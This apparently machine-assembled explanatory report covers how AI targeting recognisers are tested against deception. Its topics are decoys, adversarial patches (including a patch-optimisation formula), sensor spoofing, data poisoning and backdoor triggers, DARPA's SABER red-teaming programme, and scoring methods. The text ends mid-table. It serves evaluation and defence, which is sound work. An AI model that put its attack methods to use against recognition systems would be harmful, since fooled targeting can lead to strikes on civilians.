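# Testing AI targeting systems against deception: spoofed sensors, mimicked signatures, poisoned data and missing labels

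## What does an AI targeting system recognise, and how can it be deceived?

Automatic target recognition uses algorithms to find military objects in sensor data and assign each one to a class, such as "tank" or "lorry". Radar operators once told bombers from fighters by the sound of the returned signal. Current systems use neural networks trained on labelled examples. The recogniser is the machine-learning part of a targeting system, which finds and classifies objects.

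The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, is among the best documented of these efforts. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for Maven's work on imagery, describes software that detects, identifies and characterises objects in pictures and video. The software's detections go into the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

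Opponents have a reason to deceive software that does the first scan of a battlefield. They can try to make it miss a gun, report one that does not exist, or mistake one vehicle for another. Testers try to find out in advance how often such attempts would work.

### From the sensor to the decision

When a drone passes over a rocket launcher on a lorry chassis at the edge of a wood, the drone's sensor turns the scene into a grid of numbers. These represent brightness for a camera, heat for a thermal imager and echo strength for a radar. The pattern that the launcher leaves in those numbers is its signature, which differs from sensor to sensor. Every later step in the chain works on this signature, not the launcher itself. In late 2020, during the first of the US Army's Scarlet Dragon experiments, soldiers and marines used satellite imagery and algorithms to locate a target at Fort Liberty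 and pass it to a missile unit. Republic World's *US Army's Scarlet Dragon Experiments Revolutionize Targeting with Maven Smart System* mentions that the target was an inflatable tank. It could stand in for a real one because its appearance from above was what mattered.

Recognition has two stages. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on synthetic aperture radar (which builds an image from radar echoes), separates detection, the search for regions that may hold a target, from classification, the choice of a category for each region. Many models now do both in one pass, but the errors remain distinct. The software may miss a launcher, or it may find the launcher and label it as something else.

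Each box comes with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means that the box is right eight times in ten only if someone has calibrated the scores against measured accuracy in similar conditions. Developers or users set a threshold, and the system discards every box that scores below it. If the launcher in the wood scores 0.62, it appears on the screen at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7.

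The system then combines this detection with other sources, a step called fusion. According to CSIS, the Maven Smart System puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map, and US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Radio traffic from the edge of the wood would support the label "launcher", but fusion helps less if the opponent has falsified that traffic too.

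The last step is the decision to strike. In public demonstrations of the platform, potential targets appear in yellow boxes, and a user selects one, compares the aircraft or weapons within reach, and orders the strike. Human analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, but GZERO Media (2026), drawing on the reporter Katrina Manson, warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding. It puts the system's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. Some systems leave even less to a person. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that relied on a map drawn by a human but chose the target itself.

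### Labels, false alarms and misses

A recogniser learns from pictures in which people have marked and labelled the objects. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match those labels. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, reports that a single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labelled images. The model's label space is the full list of classes it can assign. The model identifies a rocket launcher without a definition, using whatever regularities separate the launcher pictures from the rest. The colour of the ground may be one of them.

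Testers record the results in a confusion matrix, a table that sets what was really there against what the recogniser reported. Here is one with invented figures, for a trial with 100 launchers, 100 military cargo lorries and 300 civilian lorries:

| Really there | Output: launcher | Output: military lorry | Output: civilian lorry | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 80 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
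| Military lorry | 15 | 75 | 4 | 6 |
| Civilian lorry | 10 | 20 | 255 | 15 |
| Nothing | 20 | 12 | 30 | – |

Correct answers lie on the diagonal. The recogniser found and correctly named 80 of the 100 launchers, so its recall for that class is 80%; the other 20 are misses. It output "launcher" 125 times and was right 80 times, so its precision is 64%. The other 45 outputs are false alarms, ten of them on civilian lorries. The last cell is empty because nobody can count the places where there was nothing to report.

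Precision depends heavily on what else is on the road. If the trial included 3,000 civilian lorries instead of 300, with the same error rates, the system would misclassify 100 of them as launchers. Precision would drop to 37%, with no change to the software and no enemy action. A test range with few civilian vehicles can therefore overstate the precision of a system that will be used near a motorway.

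Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Which error is worse depends on the mission. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, suggests that a system for fixing and attacking targets may need high precision even if that lowers recall, while surveillance may need the reverse.

### Deception by effect

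An opponent can protect the launcher by hiding it, which moves it into the "no output" column. Camouflage netting is meant to do this, and so are some adversarial patches, which are printed or displayed patterns computed to make a recogniser miss or misclassify an object. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences against patches that conceal cars from an aerial detector, measures an attack chiefly by how far it lowers the model's confidence. To hide a car, a patch only has to bring that confidence below the threshold.

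The choice of threshold therefore affects how easily a detector can be deceived. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compared six detectors on images of people and found that attacks succeeded more often against every one of them as the threshold rose. For the detector YOLO11s, the success rate rose from 67.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7. For GDINO-Base, it rose from 3.6% at 0.1 to 77.4% at only 0.4. The exact figures will not carry over to vehicles, but the mechanism should. The high threshold that gives a strike mission the precision it needs would then also make it easier for an attacker to hide something.

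The bottom row of the table covers the creation of false targets. A decoy does this through signature mimicry, which means producing the signature of another object, and the opponent benefits from the false alarm. Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its attacks on Ukraine, with radar signatures close enough to an armed Shahed's that defenders treat them as threats. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) puts their price below $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

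Other deceptions leave the object visible but change the class the recogniser assigns to it. If the recogniser labels the launcher a "military lorry", the vehicle stays on the map but may fall far down the target list.

Deception has the gravest consequences when it makes a system confuse military and civilian objects. A launcher that passes for a timber lorry escapes attack, but a system that mistakes a real lorry for a launcher may prompt a strike that kills the driver. An opponent might even want that strike, to discredit the side that fired. Disguising launchers as lorries also gives the other army a reason to treat lorries with suspicion. If that army lowers its threshold for identifying launchers or retrains its model accordingly, the system will classify more real lorries as launchers.

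### Deception by point of entry

The same wrong output can have quite different causes. Suppose the recogniser reports the launcher as a civilian lorry.

The crew may have altered the scene by fitting a cover that gives the vehicle a lorry's outline. The sensor then works perfectly but records a misleading object. This deception needs no access to the software, so the National Academies treat camouflage, concealment and deception as attacks that an enemy can still use when good cyber defences have kept it out of the system.

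The attacker may instead have spoofed the sensor, which means feeding it an input made to produce a false reading or classification, such as radar signals that imitate echoes. Someone standing beside the launcher would notice nothing odd about it, because only the sensor's input is false.

An attacker may also have corrupted the training data or labels months earlier, which is called data poisoning. For example, the attacker might get pictures of launchers into the collection under the label "civilian lorry". A subtler form plants a backdoor, a learned fault that has no effect until the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The recogniser could then handle launchers correctly in every trial but fail on one with a certain mark on its roof. The National Academies call testing against all possible triggers intractable. They also point out that poisoning can happen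 after delivery, when developers retrain a model on data from a battlefield that the opponent has helped to arrange.

Finally, the launcher may be a new type that has no class in the label space (a label-space omission). A recogniser that has to pick one of its known classes will then pick a wrong one. The opponent can cause this error without tampering with anything, simply by fielding a vehicle that the developers did not foresee.

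All four cases appear in the same cell of a tester's confusion matrix, but they need different remedies. Driving a disguised launcher across a test range can expose the first, but it won't reveal a backdoor unless the trigger happens to be present. The cases also differ in how much access the attacker needs. The National Academies judge that attacks requiring unimpeded access to the model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected systems, but add that an attacker can develop a deception on a more accessible model and then use it against the protected one. They also warn that ordinary intrusion into software and networks may be a larger risk than any of the newer methods.

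### Weather, terrain and ordinary error

Recognisers fail even when nobody is trying to deceive them. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson's book also reports trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of an earlier Bloomberg report, says that Maven made correct identifications about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its training data was skewed towards deserts. These figures describe past performance, and CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024.

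Research on driving shows how such failures happen. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies in which researchers set detection thresholds on familiar data and then switched to unfamiliar data. In one, the detector's errors were mostly missed objects. In the other, which used artificial fog, recalibration improved the confidence scores, but the detector still placed its bounding boxes less accurately. Well-calibrated confidence scores therefore don't guarantee that the recogniser can still find the launcher in fog.

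The National Academies define "AI corruption" to include both deliberate causes of failure, such as sabotage, and unintentional ones, such as heavy rain. This grouping makes sense for engineers who want the system to keep working, but a test of deception has to separate the two. If the system fails to report a camouflaged launcher in fog, the tester needs to repeat the test with the same launcher in the same fog, without the camouflage. Otherwise, a failure caused by the fog could be attributed to the camouflage. The usual measure, attack success rate, accounts for this by counting only objects that the recogniser handles correctly when there is no attack.

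The remedy also depends on whether an error comes from natural conditions or deliberate deception. Adding snowy pictures to the training set can help a system cope with snow, but an opponent can change its methods after developers retrain the system. It can also take advantage of natural conditions by waiting for snow before moving a launcher.

### Chinese "counter-AI" doctrine

Writers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) have discussed these weaknesses for years. In May 2020 the army's newspaper, PLA Daily (2020), published a warning that AI algorithms built on big data remain fragile when the data are poisoned. An article in PLA Daily (2021) recalled that before the Normandy landings the Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy. The article predicted that data deception would spread from people to machines as machines began to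 recognise and strike targets on their own.

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, Defense One, November 2025) describes what has since become a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare", whose targets are data, algorithms and computing power. Operations against data include feeding in junk inputs, corrupting training examples, and changing a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signature so that it resembles another type. Operations against algorithms use crafted inputs and unexpected manoeuvres to exploit weaknesses in a model. Operations against computing power range from physical and cyber strikes on data centres to floods of electromagnetic noise that tie up processors. A PLA Daily series argued in May 2025 that attacking all three at once is the most reliable approach.

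Most of the deceptions above fall under the first two headings. The third has more to do with denial, because a processor swamped by noise may produce no classification.

The article's main example is a night exercise at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, China's largest training base. T2COM's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026), a US Army paper, describes the base as the direct counterpart of the American National Training Center. In the exercise, the Blue Force struck the Red Force's artillery and appeared to destroy it. As Blue began to move to avoid return fire, exercise control stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its own fire units. The Red commander later explained that he had spread decoy guns over the range, along with "professional stand-ins", which were imitated signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted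 targeting had directed fire at these false targets, and the firing had revealed the positions of Blue's guns.

This account relies on Chinese military media, and its explanation of the result comes from the winning commander. It doesn't give the date of the exercise, the number of decoys or a breakdown of the errors, so readers cannot tell whether Blue's recogniser misclassified the decoys or its officers would have fired anyway. The ruse does not depend on AI. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* reports that, in an American exercise, a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division used inflatable guns and false radio signals to lure its opponents into attacking and revealing their positions. Experts told Euronews (Desmarais, 2026) that the true extent of China's military AI remains unclear, and the same caution applies to its means of defeating other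 countries' AI.

The Chinese material is stronger as evidence of intent. Defense One also cites a drone regiment that added "real and fake targets" to its drills in August 2023, and Chinese firms that advertise full-scale inflatable decoys of radar vehicles. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the US Army's new concept of operations. Maurin, who served at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys, argues that deception should target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as the enemy commander. He saw Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call, but he writes that the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal and "not an observed result".

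## How is a deception test designed and scored?

To test a proposal like Maurin's, testers need to compare results with and without the deception, as for the launcher in the fog. Ordinary trials are not enough because, according to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), validating a model only under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it will behave once an adversary is active.

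### From the threat model to the retest

A test begins with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The crew of the rocket launcher at the edge of the wood, for example, might want the drone's recogniser to report nothing. They might know roughly what kind of model the drone carries but have never had a copy, and they might have twenty minutes to cover the vehicle and no access to the drone's software. Testers use the threat model to avoid wasting time on attacks that no crew could carry out, and to define success. If the recogniser labels the launcher a lorry, the attack has failed for a crew that wanted no report at all, but succeeded for one that only wanted the launcher to drop down the target list.

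The testers then decide how much to tell the red team, the group that plays the adversary. In a white-box test, the red team has the model's internal parameters and can use them to compute a deceptive pattern. In a black-box test, it has only the model's outputs, or nothing. Grey-box tests lie in between. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ready-made detector whose training images are public but too numerous for the team to look through. Most published attacks assume extensive access to the model. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) treats their results as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, though the bound covers only methods that somebody has tried. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness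 (SABER)* (2025) calls it an open question whether real attacks would reach that bound.

Testers next specify the range, viewing angle, light, weather, confidence threshold and software version. They need to specify the version because retraining changes a model's behaviour, and training involves so much randomness that results are often hard to reproduce. Testers also have to keep attacks from interfering with one another. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) warns that such interference can occur when several patches are tested together, making it hard to isolate the effect of each.

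Testers measure performance without the deception, then apply it and repeat the same passes. It is better to alternate covered and uncovered passes, because if they fly every uncovered pass in the morning and every covered pass in the afternoon, the results will reflect the change in shadows as well as the cover.

After scoring, the developers try to fix the system. They might add pictures of the covered launcher to the training set, lower the threshold or require confirmation from another sensor. Any of these changes can worsen the system's ordinary performance, so the retest needs a new baseline. It also needs attacks that the developers have not seen, because a model retrained on one pattern may handle only that pattern, and a capable opponent will study the fix before designing the next attack.

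### Counting the failures

Suppose that a trial involves 200 vehicles. Without the attack, the recogniser detects 180 of them. With the attack, it detects 45 of those 180. The attack success rate is the share of correctly handled objects that the attack turns into errors:

Attack success rate = (180 − 45) / 180 = 135/180 = 75%

The success rate should count only vehicles that the recogniser detects without the attack. Dividing all the undetected vehicles by all the vehicles would give 155/200, or 77.5%, which credits the attack with 20 vehicles that the recogniser had missed anyway. The error is small here because the recogniser is good, but it grows as the recogniser gets worse. If the recogniser had detected 100 of the 200 vehicles without the attack and 25 of those with it, the success rate would still be 75%, but the wrong formula would give 87.5%.

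Some researchers report the loss in detection instead. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) subtracts the detection rate under attack from the rate without it. In the 200-vehicle trial, if the recogniser still misses the other 20, detection falls from 90% to 22.5%, a loss of 67.5 percentage points. This loss is the share of all vehicles that the attack hides, whereas the success rate is the share hidden among those the recogniser would otherwise have found.

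Both figures concern misses. Testers score a decoy by counting false alarms. If the recogniser reports 30 out of 40 decoys as launchers, the decoys have also succeeded 75% of the time, but this 75% doesn't measure how many real launchers the recogniser missed. It might report most of the decoys and still find every real vehicle. Testers therefore need to record misses and false alarms separately, with and without the attack, and to count wrong labels separately from both.

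Testers also need a rule for what counts as a detection. The usual rule compares the recogniser's box with the object's true box by "intersection over union", the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the value falls below a set minimum, the object counts as missed. Under this rule, an attack that shrinks the box to the front third of a launcher succeeds. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study of driverless cars, uses a stricter rule, under which an attack fails if any predicted box overlaps the object even slightly. It also scores whole images instead of single objects. The stricter overlap rule seems more sensible for a weapon, since a box around a third of a launcher is probably enough to aim at.

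Change in confidence is a finer measure, because it can show that an attack weakened a detection without removing it. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), the average confidence of the detector YOLOv3 was 0.96 on clean images and 0.55 on images with digitally inserted patches. If testers publish only the average, readers cannot tell how many detections were lost. At a threshold of 0.5, a detector that gave every object about 0.55 would lose none, while one that gave half the objects 0.95 and the other half 0.15 would lose half.

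An average over viewpoints has the same weakness. A cover may work from directly above and fail from the side, but an opponent who knows the drone's route only needs it to work from the angles on that route. *AdvScene* (2026) therefore reports success separately for each group of viewing conditions, along with "attack gain", the additional failure that the patch causes in each group. If the recogniser misses 40% of the vehicles at a steep angle with the patch and 30% without it, the attack gain is 10 percentage points, and the other 30 are due to the angle.

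Ten video frames from one pass over a launcher are not ten independent trials, because whatever fooled the recogniser in one frame is likely to be there in the next. The driving study took 8 to 12 frames from each approach and used a statistical method that allows for this correlation. It also measured the longest unbroken run of successful frames, because a targeting system that tracks objects over time may lose a vehicle after ten misses in a row but be unaffected by ten scattered misses.

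### Plain covers and random noise

A large pattern on a vehicle's roof may defeat a recogniser in 75% of trials only because it covers features the recogniser relies on, such as hatches and windscreens. To find out whether the pattern's design matters, testers repeat the trials with a plain cover of the same size in the same place.

Suppose the recogniser still detects 60 of the 180 vehicles under a plain grey cover, and the 45 it detects under the computed pattern are all among those 60. The plain cover alone then causes 120 misses, and the computed pattern adds only 15.

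The obvious correction is to subtract the plain cover's success rate from the pattern's: 75% minus 67% leaves 8 points. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* argues that subtraction can understate the pattern's effect when the plain cover causes many failures. In this example, 120 vehicles had already dropped out, so the pattern had only 60 left on which to show any effect. The study's own measure, conditional attack success rate, counts only those survivors:

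Conditional attack success rate = (60 − 45) / 60 = 15/60 = 25%

One trial can therefore yield 75%, 8 points or 25%, depending on the question. The choice of score can also distort comparisons between models. In the same study, the grey patch most affected the most precise models, which drew tight boxes around the target. Once the patch covered the middle of the target, those boxes no longer overlapped enough with the true outline to pass, while looser boxes still did. A ranking by raw success rate would have penalised the better models for their precision.

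A computed pattern is also busier than a plain cover, and perhaps any high-contrast clutter would confuse the recogniser. Testers can check this with a patch of random noise. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used both controls, a black screen and a screen of random noise. In the aerial study's digital tests, control patches generally reduced the detector's accuracy less than computed patches did, which is good evidence that the computed patterns themselves caused most of the loss.

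If a tarpaulin hides a launcher from a recogniser, the developers should care whether its computed pattern caused the failure or whether any cover would have done the same. Training the recogniser to resist computed patterns will not help if it fails under any cover.

### Digital tests, simulation, laboratory and field

Testers can run the same comparison at four levels of realism.

| Level | What the testers do | Cost | Control | Realism |
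|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Alter recorded images or sensor data | Lowest, so thousands of runs are possible | Almost complete | Leaves out printing, light and the sensor's response |
| Simulation | Build a scene in software and view it from any position | Low per run once the scene exists | High, including weather and movement | Depends on how well the software imitates surfaces and sensors |
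| Sensor hardware in a laboratory | Point a real sensor at an object or display | Moderate | High for light and position | Real sensor, artificial surroundings |
| Field trial | Use real vehicles, terrain and weather | Highest, so runs are few | Low | Highest, although colleagues play the enemy |

Digital tests are a natural way to search for weaknesses, but their scores can overstate how well a patch works in front of a camera. YOLOv3's average confidence was 0.55 with digital patches but 0.88 when the patches were printed and filmed. Faster R-CNN's was 0.98 on clean images, 0.77 with digital patches and 0.93 with printed ones. The printed patches kept only about a fifth of the digital effect against YOLOv3 and about a quarter against Faster R-CNN.

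Simulation lets testers vary conditions that are fixed in a single picture, such as the viewpoint. In *AdvScene*, the researchers computed each patch from one viewpoint and kept it unchanged while they moved the view around the scene. Software can also search for weaknesses automatically by trying combinations of conditions and concentrating on those that bring the system closest to failure. According to the white paper on civilian research, this kind of search could expose weaknesses far more cheaply than field testing. However, the paper lists jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as "next steps" for the tools it describes, so those tools cannot yet run a full deception test.

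A laboratory test uses a real sensor. The study that used black and noisy screens displayed its patches on a screen in front of a camera, so that the researchers could change only the pattern. They complain that much physical testing consists of isolated successes, which hide how limited the patches are. Their set-up makes comparisons fairer, but a screen emits light and a painted panel only reflects it, so a high score on the screen may not hold for a painted panel.

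Field trials expose a system to glare, dust, vibration and other conditions its designers may have overlooked. They are also slow and expensive, which Seif and colleagues say leads to small samples, missing scenarios and evaluations rushed for lack of range time. Even a field trial can be unrealistic if it uses simplified targets in a controlled setting.

### Combining the levels

No army can afford to test every deception in the field, so testers have to use cheaper tests to help predict the results of expensive ones. Seif and colleagues propose treating all the models, simulations and trials as one "body of evidence". Developers would summarise their early tests for the government, record how closely each test resembled real use, and establish how results at one level of testing relate to results at another. The summaries matter because the government often cannot see a contractor's raw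 data. In the article's example of a system that tracks people and vehicles in drone video, a heat map showed that most errors occurred near the edges of the picture. A field team could then use its few flights to test targets there.

To learn how results at one level relate to results at another, testers have to run the same tests at both. *AdvScene* includes matched pairs of physical and rendered scenes for this purpose. If an attack succeeds at similar viewing angles in both, testers have some reason to trust the simulator at angles they have not tested in flight. If it does not, more simulator runs will make the result more precise but will not correct the error.

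Seif and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, among other tools, for combining such results. These methods start from an estimate and revise it as evidence arrives. An example with invented numbers shows how the weight given to a simulator affects the result. Suppose a simulator predicts that a certain cover will hide the launcher 60% of the time. The testers give this prediction as much weight as 10 field trials, so they count it as 6 successes out of 10. They then run 20 field trials, and the cover works in 4. The combined estimate is (6 + 4) / (10 + 20), or 33%. If they had given the prediction the weight of 100 trials, the same field results would have produced an estimate of (60 + 4) / (100 + 20), or 53%.

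The combined score therefore depends heavily on the weight, and only the simulator's past record against field results can justify that weight. For new kinds of deception, there may be no such record. Seif and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to adapt these methods to AI systems. Their article offers a framework and an illustration, but no combined score for a working recogniser.

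### DARPA's SABER programme

The most ambitious public attempt to move such tests into the field is DARPA's SABER programme, announced in March 2025. In slides for prospective bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the programme, wrote that adversarial attacks on AI had not been "practically demonstrated in operational settings". The programme's web page, DARPA's *SABER*, repeats the statement and concludes that the operational risks remain largely unknown. DARPA's press release *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers had mostly worked in laboratories, with complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings.

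DARPA was describing a shortage of realistic tests. Its statement is easy to misread as reassurance, but it did not claim that fielded systems had withstood attack. DARPA was also making the case for a new programme, though the published research gives little reason to dispute that realistic tests are scarce.

SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest techniques and tools can assess battlefield AI more effectively than a team without them. DARPA groups the techniques under the acronym PACE:

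- physical methods, which alter the scene, for example with printed patterns;
- adversarial AI, which computes inputs that cause errors;
- cyber methods, which reach the data, the model or the links between them;
- electronic warfare, which interferes with sensors through the electromagnetic spectrum.

According to Bastian, nobody had yet combined all four in a single attack sequence. For example, a red team might break into a computer to copy a model, then use the copy to compute a better pattern for the field. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an attacker could also target the surroundings, the sensors, the data and the communications. But the rules require the attack to act through the AI, so a red team may change a sensor's input to make a vehicle steer wrongly but may not take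 over the steering directly.

The solicitation does not promise the red team passwords, pre-installed backdoors or copies of the model before the attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) commits the programme to trying white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. DARPA varies how much general information the red team receives about each system to examine how much that knowledge matters. This improves on most published research, which tends to test only one level of access. The FAQ also promises tests of poisoned data pipelines, but does not guarantee that the system's owners will retrain on the data the red team plants.

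There are two nine-month exercises. The first uses an autonomous ground vehicle, probably with cameras, thermal imaging, satellite positioning, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. The red team tries to reduce the vehicle's average speed on the way to a goal. One bidder assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, a completed DARPA programme on off-road driving, but the answer neither confirmed nor denied this. The second exercise uses drones with optical and probably thermal sensors, and the red team tries to make their reconnaissance or strike missions fail.

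These measures suit commanders, who care whether the vehicle arrives, but they are less informative about recognisers. A ground vehicle may slow down because its software has mistaken a bush for a wall, but evaluators can't tell from its speed how many objects it misclassified. The drone exercise comes closer to testing target recognition, though a mission can also fail for unrelated reasons. Unless DARPA also records the recogniser's errors, SABER could show that an attack worked but not which part of the system it affected.

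The red team's own score is a formula:

Effectiveness = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without the attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between zero and one. The three θ values are weights that add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal, the attack halves the vehicle's speed (P = 0.5), and time and cost are 0.4 and 0.3. The weighted average is 0.4, so the score is 2.5. DARPA wants the score to rise by 10%, 20% and finally 40% above the starting level, which here means a final score of 3.5. The red team could reach that by slowing the vehicle further, or by roughly halving the time and cost without doing more damage. The második route would also be worthwhile, because an enemy can repeat a cheap attack, but a reader who sees only "40% more effective" will not know which happened. The weights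 may also change between exercises, so the scores for the ground vehicle and the drones may not be comparable.

Each exercise contains four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses existing tools in the first experiment to set a baseline, then gets new tools for the other three. By then the same team will have had months to learn the system, so any improvement in its results may come partly from practice. A second team that kept the old tools throughout would help separate the effect of practice from that of the new tools, but DARPA's published plan does not include one. The plan also leaves out the repair stage of a full test cycle. DARPA will share its findings with the systems' owners, but making the systems more robust is outside SABER's scope.

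The whole programme takes 24 months:

| Programme months | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation |
| 5–13 | Ground vehicle exercise |
| 14–22 | Drone exercise |
| 23–24 | Final documents and lessons |

DARPA expected to start in November 2025, but the contracts came later. BAE Systems' contract is dated 1 February 2026, according to the award notice in SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), and is worth $3.9 million, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The contract database HigherGov lists another contract, worth up to $4.7 million, which runs from the same day to 31 January 2028 and attracted 51 bids. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

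If the 24 months began on 1 February, the ground experiments fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise runs from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the eight experiments should have been over by early December 2026, but by then only contract awards had appeared, not results. Detailed results may never become public, because participants in the exercises need a secret clearance and DARPA must approve any publication in advance.

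## Do altered appearances that fool a camera in the laboratory work in the field?

No results from SABER are available, so the public evidence about patterns that fool cameras comes mostly from tests on civilian detectors. Computed patterns can keep much of their effect after printing if the range is short and the designer knows how the detector works. There is far less evidence about long range, military vehicles or unfamiliar software. Ordinary nets and branches also cause many errors, so an army may have little reason to use anything more elaborate.

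### Adversarial examples and patches

Training adjusts the model while the pictures stay fixed, but an attacker can instead adjust a picture until the model's output is wrong. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would lower the score for "launcher", change all the pixels accordingly, and repeat.

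The earliest adversarial examples changed every pixel in a picture too slightly for people to notice. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study for the American research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues considered this impractical against a remote sensor because the attacker would first have to break into the network.

The crew of a launcher can only change the scene. An adversarial patch therefore confines the changes to one surface but allows them to be large. Its designer usually looks for the pattern that solves a problem of this form:

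P* = arg min { E[S(x, t(P))] + a·N(P) + b·V(P) }

P* is the pattern that makes the whole expression in braces as small as possible. The parts are:

- P, the pattern, which is a grid of coloured pixels;
- x, a picture of the scene, and t, a random change to the pattern's size, rotation, brightness or contrast;
- S, the highest score that the recogniser gives to any object once the pattern is in the picture;
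- E, the average over many pictures and many random changes;
- N, a penalty that grows as the colours move away from those a printer can reproduce;
- V, a penalty that grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that smoother patterns score better;
- a and b, weights that set how much the two penalties count.

A pattern that isn't designed for its average effect across many pictures might fit one picture perfectly and fail in the next. Early printed patterns had this problem, as their effect weakened after printing and photography, and again when the angle or distance changed.

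At greater distances, the camera has fewer pixels to record the pattern. If a metre-wide pattern has 5-centimetre stripes, a camera whose pixels each cover 2 centimetres records the stripes, but at 25 centimetres per pixel, five stripes fall into every pixel and the camera records only their average colour. A low viewing angle makes a roof pattern appear as a thin strip, and shade or glare alters its colours. The camera then sharpens the picture, removes noise and compresses it, in ways that vary between camera models. The average in the formula protects the pattern only against changes that the designer included.

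### A patch on the roof and strips on the ground

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, by Jung Heum Woo and Eun-Kyu Lee of Incheon National University, examines whether patches that fool a detector on a computer also fool it in the field. Woo and Lee had full access to the model they attacked, a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars from above. They used three patch designs. The first covered much of the car's roof. The second placed three strips on the ground around the car, because a detector also uses the road, shadows and contrast around a vehicle. The third placed strips on only two sides.

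Their field results come from an older trial, reported in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The table of physical results cites that paper, and all eleven figures and the frame totals match. Du's team, from two Australian universities, filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The two papers therefore contain two sets of digital tests but only one field trial.

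Both papers measure the attack by its effect on objectness, YOLOv3's score between 0 and 1 for whether a box contains any object. In the digital tests, they compare each car's score in the same picture without the patch (s) and with it (s′). The reduction is (s − s′)/s, and its average over all cars is the "average objectness reduction rate". A fall from 0.90 to 0.18 is a reduction of 80%.

Nobody can film the same moment both with and without the patch, so the field trial instead uses an "objectness score ratio", which is a car's average score over all frames with the patch divided by its average over all frames without it. A ratio of 0.25 means the car kept a quarter of its average score without the patch. A low ratio indicates a strong attack, as does a high reduction rate.

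| Test | Roof patch | Strips around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, side street: objectness reduction | 72.59% | 85.51% |
| Digital, side street: reduction from a random pattern | 29.06% | 20.65% |
| Digital, side street: detector's mAP (56.22% with no patch) | 5.98% | 7.46% |
| Field, side street: score ratio | 0.197–0.343 | 0.429–0.748 |
| Field, car park: score ratio | 0.208–0.746 | not tested |

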